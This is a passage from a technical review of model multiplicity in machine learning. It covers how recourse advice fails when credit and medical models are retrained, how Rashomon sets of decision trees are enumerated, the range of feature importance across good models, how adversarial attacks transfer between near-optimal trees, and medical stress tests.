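Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, a separate paper from *Selective Ensembles*, made the differences between models much smaller. They used three credit datasets and three medical ones, which concerned epileptic seizures, fetal heart traces (CTG) and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. For each dataset they trained a base network, computed counterfactuals for the people in the validation data, and tested them on two groups of retrained networks:

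- 100 networks had the same data and settings as the base network but a new random seed.
- 100 networks had the same starting weights as one another, but each was missing one training record.

With one record missing, the data are not strictly identical, but no lender would regard the loss as new information.

They compared five methods. Two minimize the change, one measuring it as a sum of absolute changes (ℓ1) and the other as a straight-line distance (ℓ2). Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches in steadily larger balls around the person. A method by Van Looveren and Klaise pulls the search towards typical real examples. The fifth was their own version of Pawelczyk and colleagues' autoencoder search. The table gives invalidation rates in percent, first for retraining with one record missing and then for retraining with a new seed. The last three rows add stable-neighbour search (SNS),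 their proposed remedy.

| Method | German Credit | Taiwanese Credit | HELOC | Seizure | CTG | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ℓ1 | 41 / 56 | 30 / 78 | 30 / 43 | – | 7 / 29 | 44 / 35 |
| Minimum ℓ2 | 36 / 56 | 27 / 72 | 55 / 61 | 64 / 77 | 48 / 49 | 35 / 30 |
| PGD | 28 / 61 | 4 / 24 | 4 / 11 | 94 / 94 | 4 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 25 / 40 | 29 / 53 | 25 / 34 | 48 / 54 | 11 / 18 | 26 / 25 |
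| Autoencoder search | 20 / 35 | 2 / 20 | 5 / 15 | 16 / 11 | 0 / 6 | 2 / 1 |
| Minimum ℓ1 + SNS | 0 / 7 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 | – | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Minimum ℓ2 + SNS | 0 / 6 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| PGD + SNS | 0 / 12 | 0 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 16 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |

On the credit datasets, retraining with a new seed invalidated 11–78% of the recommendations from the five original methods. On German Credit, removing one of about 700 training records invalidated 20–41%. Autoencoder search had the lowest invalidation rates of the five on every dataset except HELOC, which supports Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding.

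However, the comparison is uneven because the methods did not all find counterfactuals for the same people. Autoencoder search succeeded for only 14% of people on Taiwanese Credit and 38% on German Credit, so its low invalidation rates there may come from easier cases. Minimum ℓ1 has dashes for the seizure data because it succeeded for only 14% of people, which Black and colleagues considered too few to report a result.

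The rates may not match those for rejected applicants, because Black and colleagues computed counterfactuals for everyone in the validation data, including changes that would turn a favourable decision into an unfavourable one. They also do not report the accuracy of the retrained networks. A new seed or one missing record seldom changes accuracy much, but we cannot rule out that some of the failures come from less accurate networks.

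Research on adversarial attacks makes the high failure rates of the smallest changes less surprising. Finding the smallest change that flips a decision is mathematically the same task as finding an adversarial example, and researchers first proposed PGD as an attack. Hsu and colleagues' formula for linear classifiers therefore also applies to recourse: the larger the angle between two models' weights, the less the advice from one helps under the other. The same lack of transfer that helps protect a lender from attacks also makes the smallest recourse changes fail under another model.

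### Why a larger change may not be safer

Lenders might try to make advice more stable by recommending larger changes. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) give a theoretical argument for this in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They assume that the new model's boundary has moved by a random amount that averages zero. Under that assumption, the larger of two changes recommended to the same person tends to take them farther beyond the old boundary and is less likely to fail.

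They also calculate what share of recommendations fail when a linear model's boundary moves a distance δ against the applicants. If the distances by which recommendations clear the old boundary follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/ρ, the share is 1 − e^(−ρδ). For example, if recommendations clear the old boundary by 0.1 on average and the boundary moves by 0.05, 39% of them fail.

The protection comes only from the distance beyond the boundary, and the total size of the change is a poor measure of that distance. Under Rule A, an applicant with an income of −2 must raise it by 2 to reach the boundary, and one with an income of −0.30 must raise it by 0.30. Both end up exactly on the boundary, so the applicant who made the larger change is no safer.

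Neural networks add a further difficulty because their boundaries can bend. Black and colleagues prove that even a network with one hidden layer can have two boundary segments placed so that moving away from one brings the person closer to the other. An applicant who moves well past the nearest segment may therefore approach another, and a small shift in that second segment can undo the approval. A linear model has only one boundary, so moving farther past it always helps.

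Their experiments support this. On Taiwanese Credit, both PGD and minimum ℓ2 found a counterfactual for everyone. PGD's changes had an average length of 0.75, and retraining with a new seed invalidated 24% of them. The minimum ℓ2 changes averaged 2.65 (the search evidently did not find the true minimum), and retraining with a new seed invalidated 72%. Across all five methods, the length of a change explained between 1% and 17% of the variation in invalidation, depending on the dataset.

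These percentages understate the value of extra distance for any one person because they pool people who start close to the boundary with people who start far from it and need large changes just to reach it. Black and colleagues conclude that a stable recommendation probably has to require a larger change than the minimum, but that size alone cannot identify which recommendations are stable.

### Stable-neighbour search

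Black and colleagues instead look for points where the network is confident and its score changes slowly. They consider a simplified kind of retraining that alters only the last layer, and prove an upper limit on how much it can change the network's average gradient around a point. They use the gradient as an indicator of where nearby boundaries lie. The limit is lower where the earlier layers' outputs change less steeply with the input, and one of its terms shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

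This motivates the method but does not guarantee validity. The limit is also loose, because it stays above zero even if retraining leaves every weight unchanged.

The search starts from a counterfactual that another method has found. Let σ(x) be the network's score for the desired decision, between 0 and 1. Within a fixed distance of the starting point, the search looks for the x′ that maximizes

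∫₀¹ σ(t x′) dt,

which is the average score along the straight line from an input of all zeros to x′. In practice, the software averages the score at ten points on this line. A direct search for points with a high score and a gentle slope would require second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a network. The average is a cheaper substitute. It is high when the score rises early on the line and stays high, which favours points on a broad plateau.

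The choice of line is somewhat arbitrary, because the all-zeros input represents a different kind of applicant in each dataset. It is the average applicant in German Credit, where the features are standardized, and an applicant with the lowest value of every feature in HELOC, where the features run from 0 to 1.

Stable-neighbour search nevertheless cut the share of minimum ℓ2 changes invalidated by a new seed from 72% to 4% on Taiwanese Credit, and from 61% to 0% on HELOC. The failure rate remained highest on the seizure data, at 13–16%. The version of the search that produced the smallest changes also produced smaller changes than autoencoder search on five of the six datasets.

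But these results required considerably larger changes from the person. The objective contains no penalty for distance, so the search tends to use most of the distance it is allowed. On HELOC it could move up to about 1.7 from the starting point, and the average length of the minimum ℓ2 changes rose from 0.11 to 1.71. With features between 0 and 1, this is almost as far as moving three features from one end of their range to the other. A lower limit on distance might have given enough stability with smaller changes.

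It is also unclear whether people could carry out the changes. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) records whether each method is limited to changes that people can make and to plausible combinations of features. It lists neither property for stable-neighbour search.

### When the data change as well

Lenders usually replace a model because they have new data, whereas multiplicity can arise without any. To study the effect of new data, Rawal and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and generated recommendations for the people it rejected. They then trained a second model, with the same type and settings, on a changed dataset and counted how many people would still be rejected after following their recommendations.

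The experiments used three kinds of change, replacing bail records from 1978 with records from 1980, school records from Jordan with records from Kuwait, and the German Credit data with a corrected version. The table shows the results for the bail records, by far the largest of the three datasets. "Minimum distance" is a gradient-based search for the closest approved point.

| Model | Accuracy, 1978 and 1980 (%) | Invalidated, minimum distance (%) | Invalidated, actionable recourse (%) |
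|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94 and 95.4 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| Linear support vector machine | 81 and 78.9 | 100 | 3.1 |
| Random forest | 99 and 99.5 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Boosted trees | 100 and 99.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Small neural network | 99 and 99.4 | 91.4 | 19.3 |
| Larger neural network | 99 and 99.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The second logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the first, but it rejected nearly everyone who would have followed the recourse recommended under the first. Among the other models, the recourse failure rate ranged from 0% to 100%, with no clear relationship to accuracy.

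The school data also produced high rates, from 30% to 100%, but they have only 129 and 122 records. On German Credit, random forests invalidated 35–37% of the recommendations from these two methods and 96% of those from a third, causal method, which accounts for how changing one feature affects others.

Rawal and colleagues did not retrain on unchanged data for comparison, so their failure rates can combine the effects of new data and a new seed. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution for any dataset, so a new seed would change almost nothing and the model's failures must come from the data. We cannot separate the two effects for the small neural network. In Black and colleagues' experiment, a new seed alone invalidated more than half of the smallest changes on several datasets.

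A simulation by Rawal and colleagues isolates the effect of the data. They used the same rule as Rule C, with two uncorrelated features, and then changed how much the second feature counted or shifted the averages of both features. All the models were more than 99% accurate. Invalidation generally grew with the size of the change and reached 100% in some cases, but when the averages shifted downwards, the old advice still worked.

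Jiang and colleagues treat robustness to model changes and robustness to multiplicity as separate problems, listing 18 methods for the first and only three for the second. They count stable-neighbour search among the 18, although the networks with new seeds in Black and colleagues' experiment were trained on exactly the same data.

The difference between retraining on new data and retraining with a new random seed matters when a lender has to justify rejecting an applicant who followed its recommendation. If new data show that people with a certain income now default more often, the lender has a reason to reject an applicant it would have approved last year. If only the seed has changed, the lender has no new information about the applicant or other borrowers.

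### Whether the early results hold

Most of the evidence that recourse transfers poorly is several years old. Ganesh and colleagues' review of the literature up to the end of 2024 cites four studies, including the one by Pawelczyk and colleagues, for the finding that counterfactuals often fail to transfer between equally good models. Newer work concentrates on remedies, but its experiments include some relevant measurements.

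The most useful come from *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, where Jabbari asks whether a suitable change exists at all. For German Credit, Jabbari trained 24 linear models of similar accuracy and gave each person a budget of 2, which is enough to move one feature by two standard deviations. The results separate three requirements:

- For 92.5% of the pairings of a person with a model, some affordable change satisfies that model.
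- For 64.4% of people, every model has an affordable change that satisfies it, though the changes may differ.
- For 57.2% of people, a single affordable change satisfies all 24 models.

These are the best results that any method could achieve, so more than four in ten people had no recommendation within the budget that would be safe under every model. With a budget of 5, nearly everyone had one. The problem on this dataset is therefore mainly the cost of safe recommendations, as the early studies suggested.

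Jabbari also repeated a form of the transfer test with neural networks, using the smallest change that satisfied all 12 networks in a set. On German Credit, with a budget of 3, the method found such a change for 94% of people. Jabbari then tested the changes on 50 new networks, which had different starting weights and used different subsets of the features. None of the German Credit changes satisfied all 50, and the highest share that did on any of the six datasets was 2%.

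This test is far stricter than the early ones, which may explain why its result looks worse. If each new network independently approved 90% of the changes, all 50 would approve only 0.5% of them. The result is compatible with a failure rate of 10% per network, which is lower than most of the rates for a new seed in Black and colleagues' experiment. It confirms that the smallest changes are fragile, even when they already satisfy a dozen models. It can't be used to check a particular early figure, such as the 56% for German Credit, because it counts only the changes that all the networks approve.

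### Why other models matter to an applicant

A lender could object that it uses one model at a time, so an applicant has to satisfy only that model, and how 100 other networks would classify the applicant is irrelevant.

The objection is correct while the model stays in use. Whether the model is still in use when the applicant returns depends on how long the applicant needs to act and how often the lender replaces it. Suppose the lender retrains every R months, an applicant is rejected at a random point in this cycle, and following the advice takes T months. The chance that the lender has replaced the model before the applicant returns is T/R, or 1 if T exceeds R. The chance that the advice fails is this probability times the invalidation rate. If the lender replaces the model several times before the applicant returns, only the latest model matters, so the risk does not keep growing.

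With yearly retraining and an invalidation rate of 56%, advice fails about 5% of the time if it takes one month to follow, 28% if it takes six months, and 56% if it takes a year or more.

The time needed to follow a recommendation varies greatly, even within one set. Pawelczyk and colleagues reproduce an example in which an applicant can cut the number of credit cards from five to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open savings and retirement accounts. The applicant could close two cards in days, but might need many months to repay $2,250. Autoencoder search recommends a clean payment record, which takes longer still because the applicant can only wait for old late payments to drop out of the record. So the advice most likely to remain valid after a model change may also take the longest to follow, which leaves the most time for such a change to happen.

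This extra time is usually worth accepting. On Taiwanese Credit, stable-neighbour search made the minimum ℓ2 changes about 1.8 times as large but cut the invalidation rate from 72% to 4%. If the time needed to make a change grows in proportion to its distance, the risk of invalidation still falls by about 90%.

It is harder to establish how often lenders replace their models. Rawal and colleagues write that banks retrain periodically, but their paper gives no interval, and none of the three early studies measured how long applicants take to act. But a lender knows its own retraining schedule and could estimate the risk before giving advice.

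The lender could also remove the risk by promising to judge returning applicants with the model it used to advise them. If the new model is only as accurate as the old one, the lender has no evidence that using it would lead to better decisions about these people. The promise is harder to defend after the data have changed, because using the old model may mean approving people who are now likely to default. In 2020, Pawelczyk and colleagues knew of no legal framework for cases in which an update makes earlier advice harder to act on.

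Even a bank that never replaces its model has to choose one at the start. In the loan example, the applicant must raise income if the bank happened to choose Rule A, but savings if it chose Rule B. The two rules are equally accurate, so the bank cannot cite accuracy as the reason for requiring one rather than the other.

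## Studies that enumerate near-optimal models

A bank that wants to know all its options needs to enumerate the Rashomon set, which means listing every near-optimal model. The highest and lowest values of any quantity on that list are then exact for the chosen model class, data and tolerance. Retraining does not produce such a list. Suppose one near-optimal model in 10,000 gives income the opposite role from the rest. A random draw of 36 models from the Rashomon set, the number in each of Brunet and colleagues' mixed sets, would have a 0.4% chance of including such a model. Retraining is not even a random draw, because a training procedure returns some good models often and others never.

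Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, measured how many near-optimal trees retraining misses. They wrote TreeFARMS, the first program to list all near-optimal trees for real datasets, and compared it with four ways of producing many trees. Three of these fitted trees to many random subsets of the data, and the fourth sampled trees from a Bayesian model. On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, the Bayesian method found 488 distinct trees and the others found about 20,000 each, and most of the trees from all four methods were not near-optimal. The best tree for a subset may not be near-optimal on the full data.

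How much this matters depends on what is being measured. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compares a collection of trained models with the full TreeFARMS list on three datasets. On all three, the trained models understated the share of cases that receive conflicting predictions. In one comparison, the full list had over two million trees, which gave conflicting predictions for 52% of cases. A case counts as conflicting if even one tree's prediction differs from the others, so any sample of trees will tend to understate the share. The paper nevertheless concludes that its trained models approximate the full set closely.

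Once the list of near-optimal trees exists, the bank can deploy any tree on it, including one that no training procedure would ever return. This makes such trees harder to dismiss as irrelevant in practice, although an applicant who wonders whether next year's model will give different reasons could reasonably ignore them.

### How TreeFARMS searches

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions one after another and gives everyone who ends in the same leaf the same prediction. Its depth is the largest number of questions it asks anyone. A tree is either a single leaf or a first question followed by two smaller trees, so with k possible questions the number of trees of depth at most d is

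N(d, k) = 1 + k × N(d − 1, k − 1)², with N(0, k) = 1.

For 20 questions and a depth of four, this gives 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees, the figure that Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) cite in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*. No computer can check them all, but only a minute fraction are near-optimal, and TreeFARMS avoids checking most of the others by proving that whole families of trees contain no near-optimal tree.

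It scores each tree by its share of errors on the training data plus a penalty λ for each leaf, so lower is better. The search then runs as follows:

1. An existing program, GOSDT, finds the best possible score.
2. TreeFARMS multiplies this score by 1 + ε to get the threshold for the Rashomon set.
3. It builds trees from the first question downwards. At any point some leaves are final and others are still open to further questions.
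4. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the lowest score that any completion could reach. If this is above the threshold, it discards the unfinished tree and everything that could grow from it.
5. It combines the surviving branches into complete trees.

Suppose there are 1,000 records, λ is 0.01, and the best tree has three leaves and misclassifies 17% of the records. Its score is 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20, and with ε = 0.1 the threshold is 0.22. An unfinished tree has four leaves, and its final leaves already misclassify 190 records. Even if its other leaves make no errors, it will score at least 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23, so TreeFARMS discards it.

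A second bound lets TreeFARMS discard more trees. Some people have identical answers to every question but different outcomes, and no tree can be right about all of them. Suppose the final leaves misclassify 150 people, which makes the simple bound 0.19, too low to discard the tree. If the open leaves also contain 35 people who are outnumbered by people with the same answers and the opposite outcome, those 35 errors are unavoidable. The second bound includes them, which raises it to 0.225, and TreeFARMS discards the tree.

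Both bounds assume the best case for the unfinished part, so they never remove a tree that belongs in the set. Programs that look for a single best tree use some stronger shortcuts. Xin and colleagues had to switch off two of these in GOSDT because the shortcuts could remove near-optimal trees.

The results are also hard to store. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, one setting with a tolerance of 15% produced 10¹² trees. TreeFARMS saves memory by storing shared branches once and grouping those with equal scores. If 1,000 left branches and 1,000 right branches can follow a tree's first question, and every pairing meets the threshold, 2,000 stored branches represent a million trees. When the set is still too large to work with, the user can sample trees from the stored structure with equal probability, which retraining cannot do.

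### Ordered and approximate searches

Users must set a tolerance before running TreeFARMS, which can sort its trees only after finding them all. If the tolerance is too high, the program may have to find billions of trees, and a user who stops it early may not have the best ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* introduced SORTD in 2025. This program produces trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any time and still have a complete Rashomon set for some smaller tolerance.

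It does this by keeping a sorted list for each branch and combining the lists only as needed. Suppose the two best left branches after some question score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right branches score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. The next best uses either the second left branch, giving 0.50, or the second right branch, giving 0.42. SORTD returns the tree at 0.42 and keeps the one at 0.50 for later.

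SORTD also saves time on the last two levels of a tree by counting how many people answer yes to each question and each pair of questions, then getting the other counts by subtraction instead of going through the records again. If 300 people who defaulted have low income and 120 of them also have low savings, then 180 have low income without low savings. In the experiments, SORTD was up to 100 times as fast as the previous best program. It finds every near-optimal tree, though its running time can still grow exponentially with depth.

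PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, gives up the guarantee of completeness to run faster. For each possible question, it uses a quick heuristic to finish both sides of the tree. If the finished tree scores worse than the threshold, PRAXIS discards the question at that point in the tree. TreeFARMS discards a branch only when even the best imaginable completion is too poor. With a threshold of 0.22, PRAXIS drops a question whose quick completion scores 0.23, even if a slower search would have found one at 0.215.

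Heile and colleagues report that PRAXIS is orders of magnitude faster than exact and earlier approximate programs, uses orders of magnitude less memory, and regularly recovers almost all the near-optimal trees. On a dataset of news articles, with trees of depth five, it recovered nearly all of them. They also prove that its running time is at most proportional to the number of near-optimal trees times n·k³·d³, for n records, k questions and depth d. TreeFARMS and SORTD can take exponential time for each tree they return.

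A high recovery rate is reassuring for averages across the set, but less so for extremes. The trees that PRAXIS misses tend to begin with questions that a quick heuristic rates poorly, such as those that help only in combination with others. If a feature matters most in those trees, PRAXIS could find 99% of the set and still understate the feature's highest importance.

### The range of a feature's importance

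Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed model class reliance to summarize explanations across a whole Rashomon set. They measure how much one model relies on a feature by replacing each person's value with that of another person chosen at random and recording how much the loss rises. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models in the set. If the lowest value is large, every model in the set relies heavily on the feature, and if the highest is small, none relies on it much.

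Suppose the bank considers only the four rules from the loan example, with the odder one now called Rule D. Fisher and colleagues normally express reliance as a ratio of losses, but Rule C makes no errors, so its ratio would mean dividing by zero. The table therefore gives the increase in the error rate in percentage points.

| Rule | Error rate (%) | Error rate with income scrambled (%) | Reliance on income | Reliance on savings |
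|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: income | 2.3 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 0 |
| B: savings | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 47.7 |
| C: sum | 0 | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| D: 3 × income − savings | 4.5 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 6.0 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the set contains only Rule C, and the model class reliance for income is the single value 25.1. With a tolerance of 0.03, the range is 0 to 47.7, and with 0.05, it is 0 to 55.7. Income is essential to predicting repayment with Rule C, the best rule, but not with every rule in the two larger sets, because Rule B doesn't use income and is 2.3 points less accurate.

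Every rule in the table relies heavily on income, savings or both, but the bank can't tell this from the ranges for the two features, which both start at 0. Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin addressed this problem in *Exploring the Cloud of Variable Importance for the Set of All Good Models* (2020). They plot each model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature, and call the set of points a variable importance cloud. Here the cloud has points at (47.7, 0), (0, 47.7), (25.1, 25.1) and (55.7, 6.0), and none near (0, 0). A lender can see from it that reliance on one feature can replace reliance on the other. Model class reliance gives only the cloud's range along each axis.

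Before TreeFARMS, researchers could calculate the range for some linear models and estimate it for random forests. Xin and colleagues calculated it exactly for sparse trees by measuring every tree in the set. They used data from a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar. Two features recording how often a person goes to bars had by far the highest values at both ends of the range, so every good tree depends on them. On COMPAS, the ranges for features describing prior offences had high upper ends, which means only that some good trees rely on them heavily.

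Xin and colleagues found that a quarter of the trees in the stored set, sampled evenly, usually reproduced the full range. For a large set, that is still far more than the few dozen models in a typical retraining experiment.

The lower end of the range needs care when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Xin and colleagues show a dataset on which the tree with the best score is a single leaf that predicts the same outcome for everyone. This tree uses no features, so the lowest reliance on every feature is 0, however informative the features are. On the same dataset, the best tree by balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, has six leaves. Xin and colleagues also prove that one can find all trees with good balanced accuracy by searching a large enough set of trees with good ordinary accuracy. A researcher who wants to know which features distinguish the rarer outcome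 should calculate the range over the trees with good balanced accuracy.

Model class reliance describes a feature's importance across the whole population, so it cannot show which reasons for rejecting a particular applicant hold in all good models. It also treats the dataset as fixed. A later method, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, addresses this second limitation by resampling the data.

### Attacking the best tree and testing the others

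The full list also lets researchers test how far an attack on one tree carries over to others. Trees have no angle between weights, so here Hsu and colleagues rely on their more general bound, which uses disagreement. Let f* be the attacked tree, f another tree, L′ the error rate on the altered inputs, and H′ the share of altered inputs on which the two trees give different predictions. Then

|L′(f) − L′(f*)| ≤ H′(f, f*).

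When the trees agree on an input, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. If an attack raises the best tree's error rate to 80%, a tree that disagrees with it on 10% of the altered inputs is still wrong on at least 70% of them.

For yes-or-no predictions the connection is even closer, because exactly one of two disagreeing trees is right. If the attack fools the best tree on every input, another tree's accuracy on those inputs equals its rate of disagreement with the best tree, so plotting one against the other would add no information. Hsu and colleagues instead measured disagreement on unaltered data, which an organization can do before any attack. Whether this disagreement predicts resistance to attack is an empirical question.

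They used TreeFARMS to list trees of depth up to five for six datasets with between 7,207 and 48,843 records, using five splits of each dataset. For each split, they attacked the best-scoring tree, allowing changes of up to 0.1 in every feature, and then tested all the other trees on the same altered inputs. The changes were presumably made to the scaled original features, since a change of 0.1 could not flip a binary feature. The last column shows whether the rank correlation between a tree's accuracy on the altered inputs and its distance from the best-scoring tree was above 0.7, with distance measured as disagreement on ordinary data.

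| Dataset | Tolerance | Average number of trees | Correlation above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.01 | 595,508 | No |
| Bank | 0.02 | 1,525,531 | No |
| COMPAS | 0.01 | 846,640 | Yes |
| Credit | 0.01 | 127,601 | Yes |
| Diabetes | 0.04 | 99,962 | Yes |
| FICO | 0.01 | 300,473 | Yes |

All six correlations were positive, so trees that differed more from the best one generally resisted the attack better. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the weaker results for Adult and Bank reflect a lack of diversity in those sets, even though Bank has the most trees. Accuracy also limits diversity. When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two trees that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of people, while two that are each 70% accurate can disagree on up to 60%.

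On Adult and Bank, some trees made exactly the same predictions as the best tree on ordinary data and still did well on the altered inputs. This is a clear case of model multiplicity, since no test on the ordinary data could have distinguished those trees from the best tree, which the attack defeated. An organization that chose a replacement by its distance from the attacked tree could therefore overlook some good candidates.

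### Attacks aimed at each tree

As with linear models, trees that resist an attack designed for the best tree can still be vulnerable to attacks designed for them. In a separate experiment, Hsu and colleagues attacked every tree individually. They used COMPAS, Credit and FICO, limited the trees to a depth of four, and allowed the attacker to change one yes-or-no answer per person. Every tree lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy, except one on Credit.

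Small trees are easy to attack because each prediction depends on very few answers. Hsu and colleagues prove a version of this for rule lists, which are trees where every question leads to a final prediction on at least one side. If a list asks about one feature at a time and its first rule predicts rejection, changing one answer is enough to make that rule reject anyone it didn't reject before. If 450 of 1,000 people should be approved and the rules before the first approval reject 50 of them, changing one answer per person raises the error rate by at least 40 percentage points.

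The loss of 60 points is not directly comparable with the transfer results, because the datasets, tree depth and type of change differ. A single changed answer may also reflect a large or a small change in the person's circumstances. The answer to "over 29?" changes if an age goes from 29 to 30, but also if it goes from 20 to 60. The experiment does show that distant trees are safer in the transfer results only because the attack was designed for another tree, not because their boundaries are better placed.

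Hsu and colleagues also tried attacks on up to ten diverse trees at once. As they added trees, changes that fooled every tree became harder to find, and accuracy under attack rose for the best, the average and the worst tree. These tests used only 100 records per dataset because the search takes exponential time, and a faster attack might do better.

They also tested ten neural networks that classify photographs of animals, a small part of a Rashomon set too large to list. Attacks designed for one network cut its accuracy from 97.3% to 44.0%, and the same attacks cut the other nine to 61.7% on average. Switching networks therefore recovers 17.7 points, but the others still lose about two-thirds as much accuracy as the target. The ten networks share most of their layers, which probably helps attacks on one work on the others.

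Publishing many trees, rather than keeping them in reserve, reveals more of the training data with each additional tree. In tests on trees fitted to 100 records, an attacker could reconstruct the records more accurately from a varied selection of trees than from similar ones.

### Choosing the most robust tree from the list

An organization might instead train a single tree specifically for robustness, using existing methods. In *The Rashomon Set Has It All* (2026), Hsu, Cao, Semenova and Zhong tested whether searching the Rashomon set works as well. They measured sparse trees on seven metrics covering properties such as fairness, stability, robustness and privacy. The Rashomon set almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the leading method designed for each property.

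This is consistent with nearly every tree failing under direct attack, because a tree that matches a specialized method need only be as robust as the trees that method produces, and those may be fragile too. The study also evaluated each property separately, so the most robust tree may not be the fairest.

An organization that searches the list can change its criteria without training again. However, choosing the best of a million trees on any measured quantity favours trees that scored well by chance on the test inputs. The organization should therefore choose the tree on one set of inputs and check it on another, as with Le and Cao's certified networks.

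### Limits of enumeration

Which models a complete list includes depends on the score that defines it. In the TreeFARMS example, the threshold was 0.22 and each leaf added 0.01 to the score. A tree with eight leaves and 15% errors scores 0.23, so it is left out even though it makes fewer errors than the best-scoring tree, which has 17%. Changing the leaf penalty or the tolerance changes the list, and neither has an obviously correct value. The score is also computed on training data, so some trees on the list may do worse on new people.

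The set of near-optimal trees is less sensitive to small changes in the data. Hsu and colleagues altered up to 6% of the records in four datasets and reran the search with the same tolerance. More than 80% of the original trees were still in the set, and when they altered 2% of the records, the sets were nearly identical.

Counts of trees can mislead because different trees may represent the same rule. A tree that approves people with high income and high savings can split on either variable first, and TreeFARMS lists both versions. This is not model multiplicity, just as reordering the units of a neural network is not. Such duplicates don't change the ends of a range, but they do affect a statement such as "70% of good trees rely on income", which gives extra weight to rules that can be written in many ways. The percentage also treats every tree on the list as equally likely, so it is weak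 evidence of what a developer would have trained.

The experiments use trees of depth four or five, and the programs require every feature to be a yes-or-no answer. Users must therefore convert income into questions such as "at least $12,500?" before the search. If no question uses $15,000 as a cut-off, the list omits every tree that would use it, along with the recourse those trees would offer. Adding questions brings the list closer to what the original data allow but makes the search much slower, a problem that PRAXIS only partly solves.

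Researchers have also enumerated near-optimal models of similar kinds. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) lists near-optimal trees that put high-risk cases near the top, such as intensive-care patients likely to die, and cites similar programs for rule lists and rule sets. For other models, researchers have to sample. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) proposes a sampling method that works with any model class and reports attributions that agree with known correct answers. But a sample cannot rule out good models outside the range it found, so the extremes of explanation, robustness and recourse remain unknown for neural networks.

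## Evidence from medical, genetic and criminal-justice models

Most of the experiments described so far used public benchmark data and models that nobody planned to deploy. Developers of medical tools or prison risk scores may have more data and expert advice, which could leave less room for arbitrary differences between models. D'Amour and colleagues tested several such models in 2020 with the stress-test protocol they used for ImageNet.

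### Eye disease and skin conditions

One of these models detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. D'Amour and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it ten times on photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. Such a model would be most useful in places with few eye specialists, where clinics may own different cameras, so the stress test used photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

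The ten networks' AUCs varied more on images from the new camera than on the standard test set. But there were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, and smaller samples give noisier results. D'Amour and colleagues compared the two standard deviations, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and obtained a one-sided p-value of 0.007. This test may not fully correct for sample size. If the networks were equally good and made independent mistakes, their AUCs would still vary about 3.6 times as much on 287 images as on 3,712.

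Calibration gives some further support. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the disease. D'Amour and colleagues plotted calibration by camera for two of the ten networks. The two networks' curves nearly coincided for the four familiar cameras but differed markedly for the new one. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get different risk figures depending on the seed, although two networks are too few to show how common such differences are.

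The second medical imaging model identifies skin conditions from photographs. D'Amour and colleagues again fine-tuned ten versions with different starting weights, then measured accuracy for each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between versions for some skin types, particularly II and IV, than it did overall. An auditor could therefore find a larger accuracy gap between skin types in one version than in another, even though the same pipeline produced both.

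The test for sampling noise was better suited to the problem here. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the images to create random groups of the same sizes as the real ones. They then checked how often accuracy varied as much across the ten networks in a random group as in the real one.

| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
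| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the variation for type IV looks systematic, and the evidence for that is weak. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory.

### Warnings of kidney injury

Hospital records allowed a more direct test of what a model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a network that predicts, every six hours, whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They used data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and trained 15 versions, with five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit (the component that carries information forward in time). On the original test data, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

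Doctors diagnose this condition from blood tests, whose timing partly reflects hospital routine. Most patients have blood taken in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other times. A network can learn to treat an unusual test time as a warning sign, but this may fail in a hospital with a different routine. To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues shifted each patient's whole record by a fixed number of hours. In a second version, they also deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

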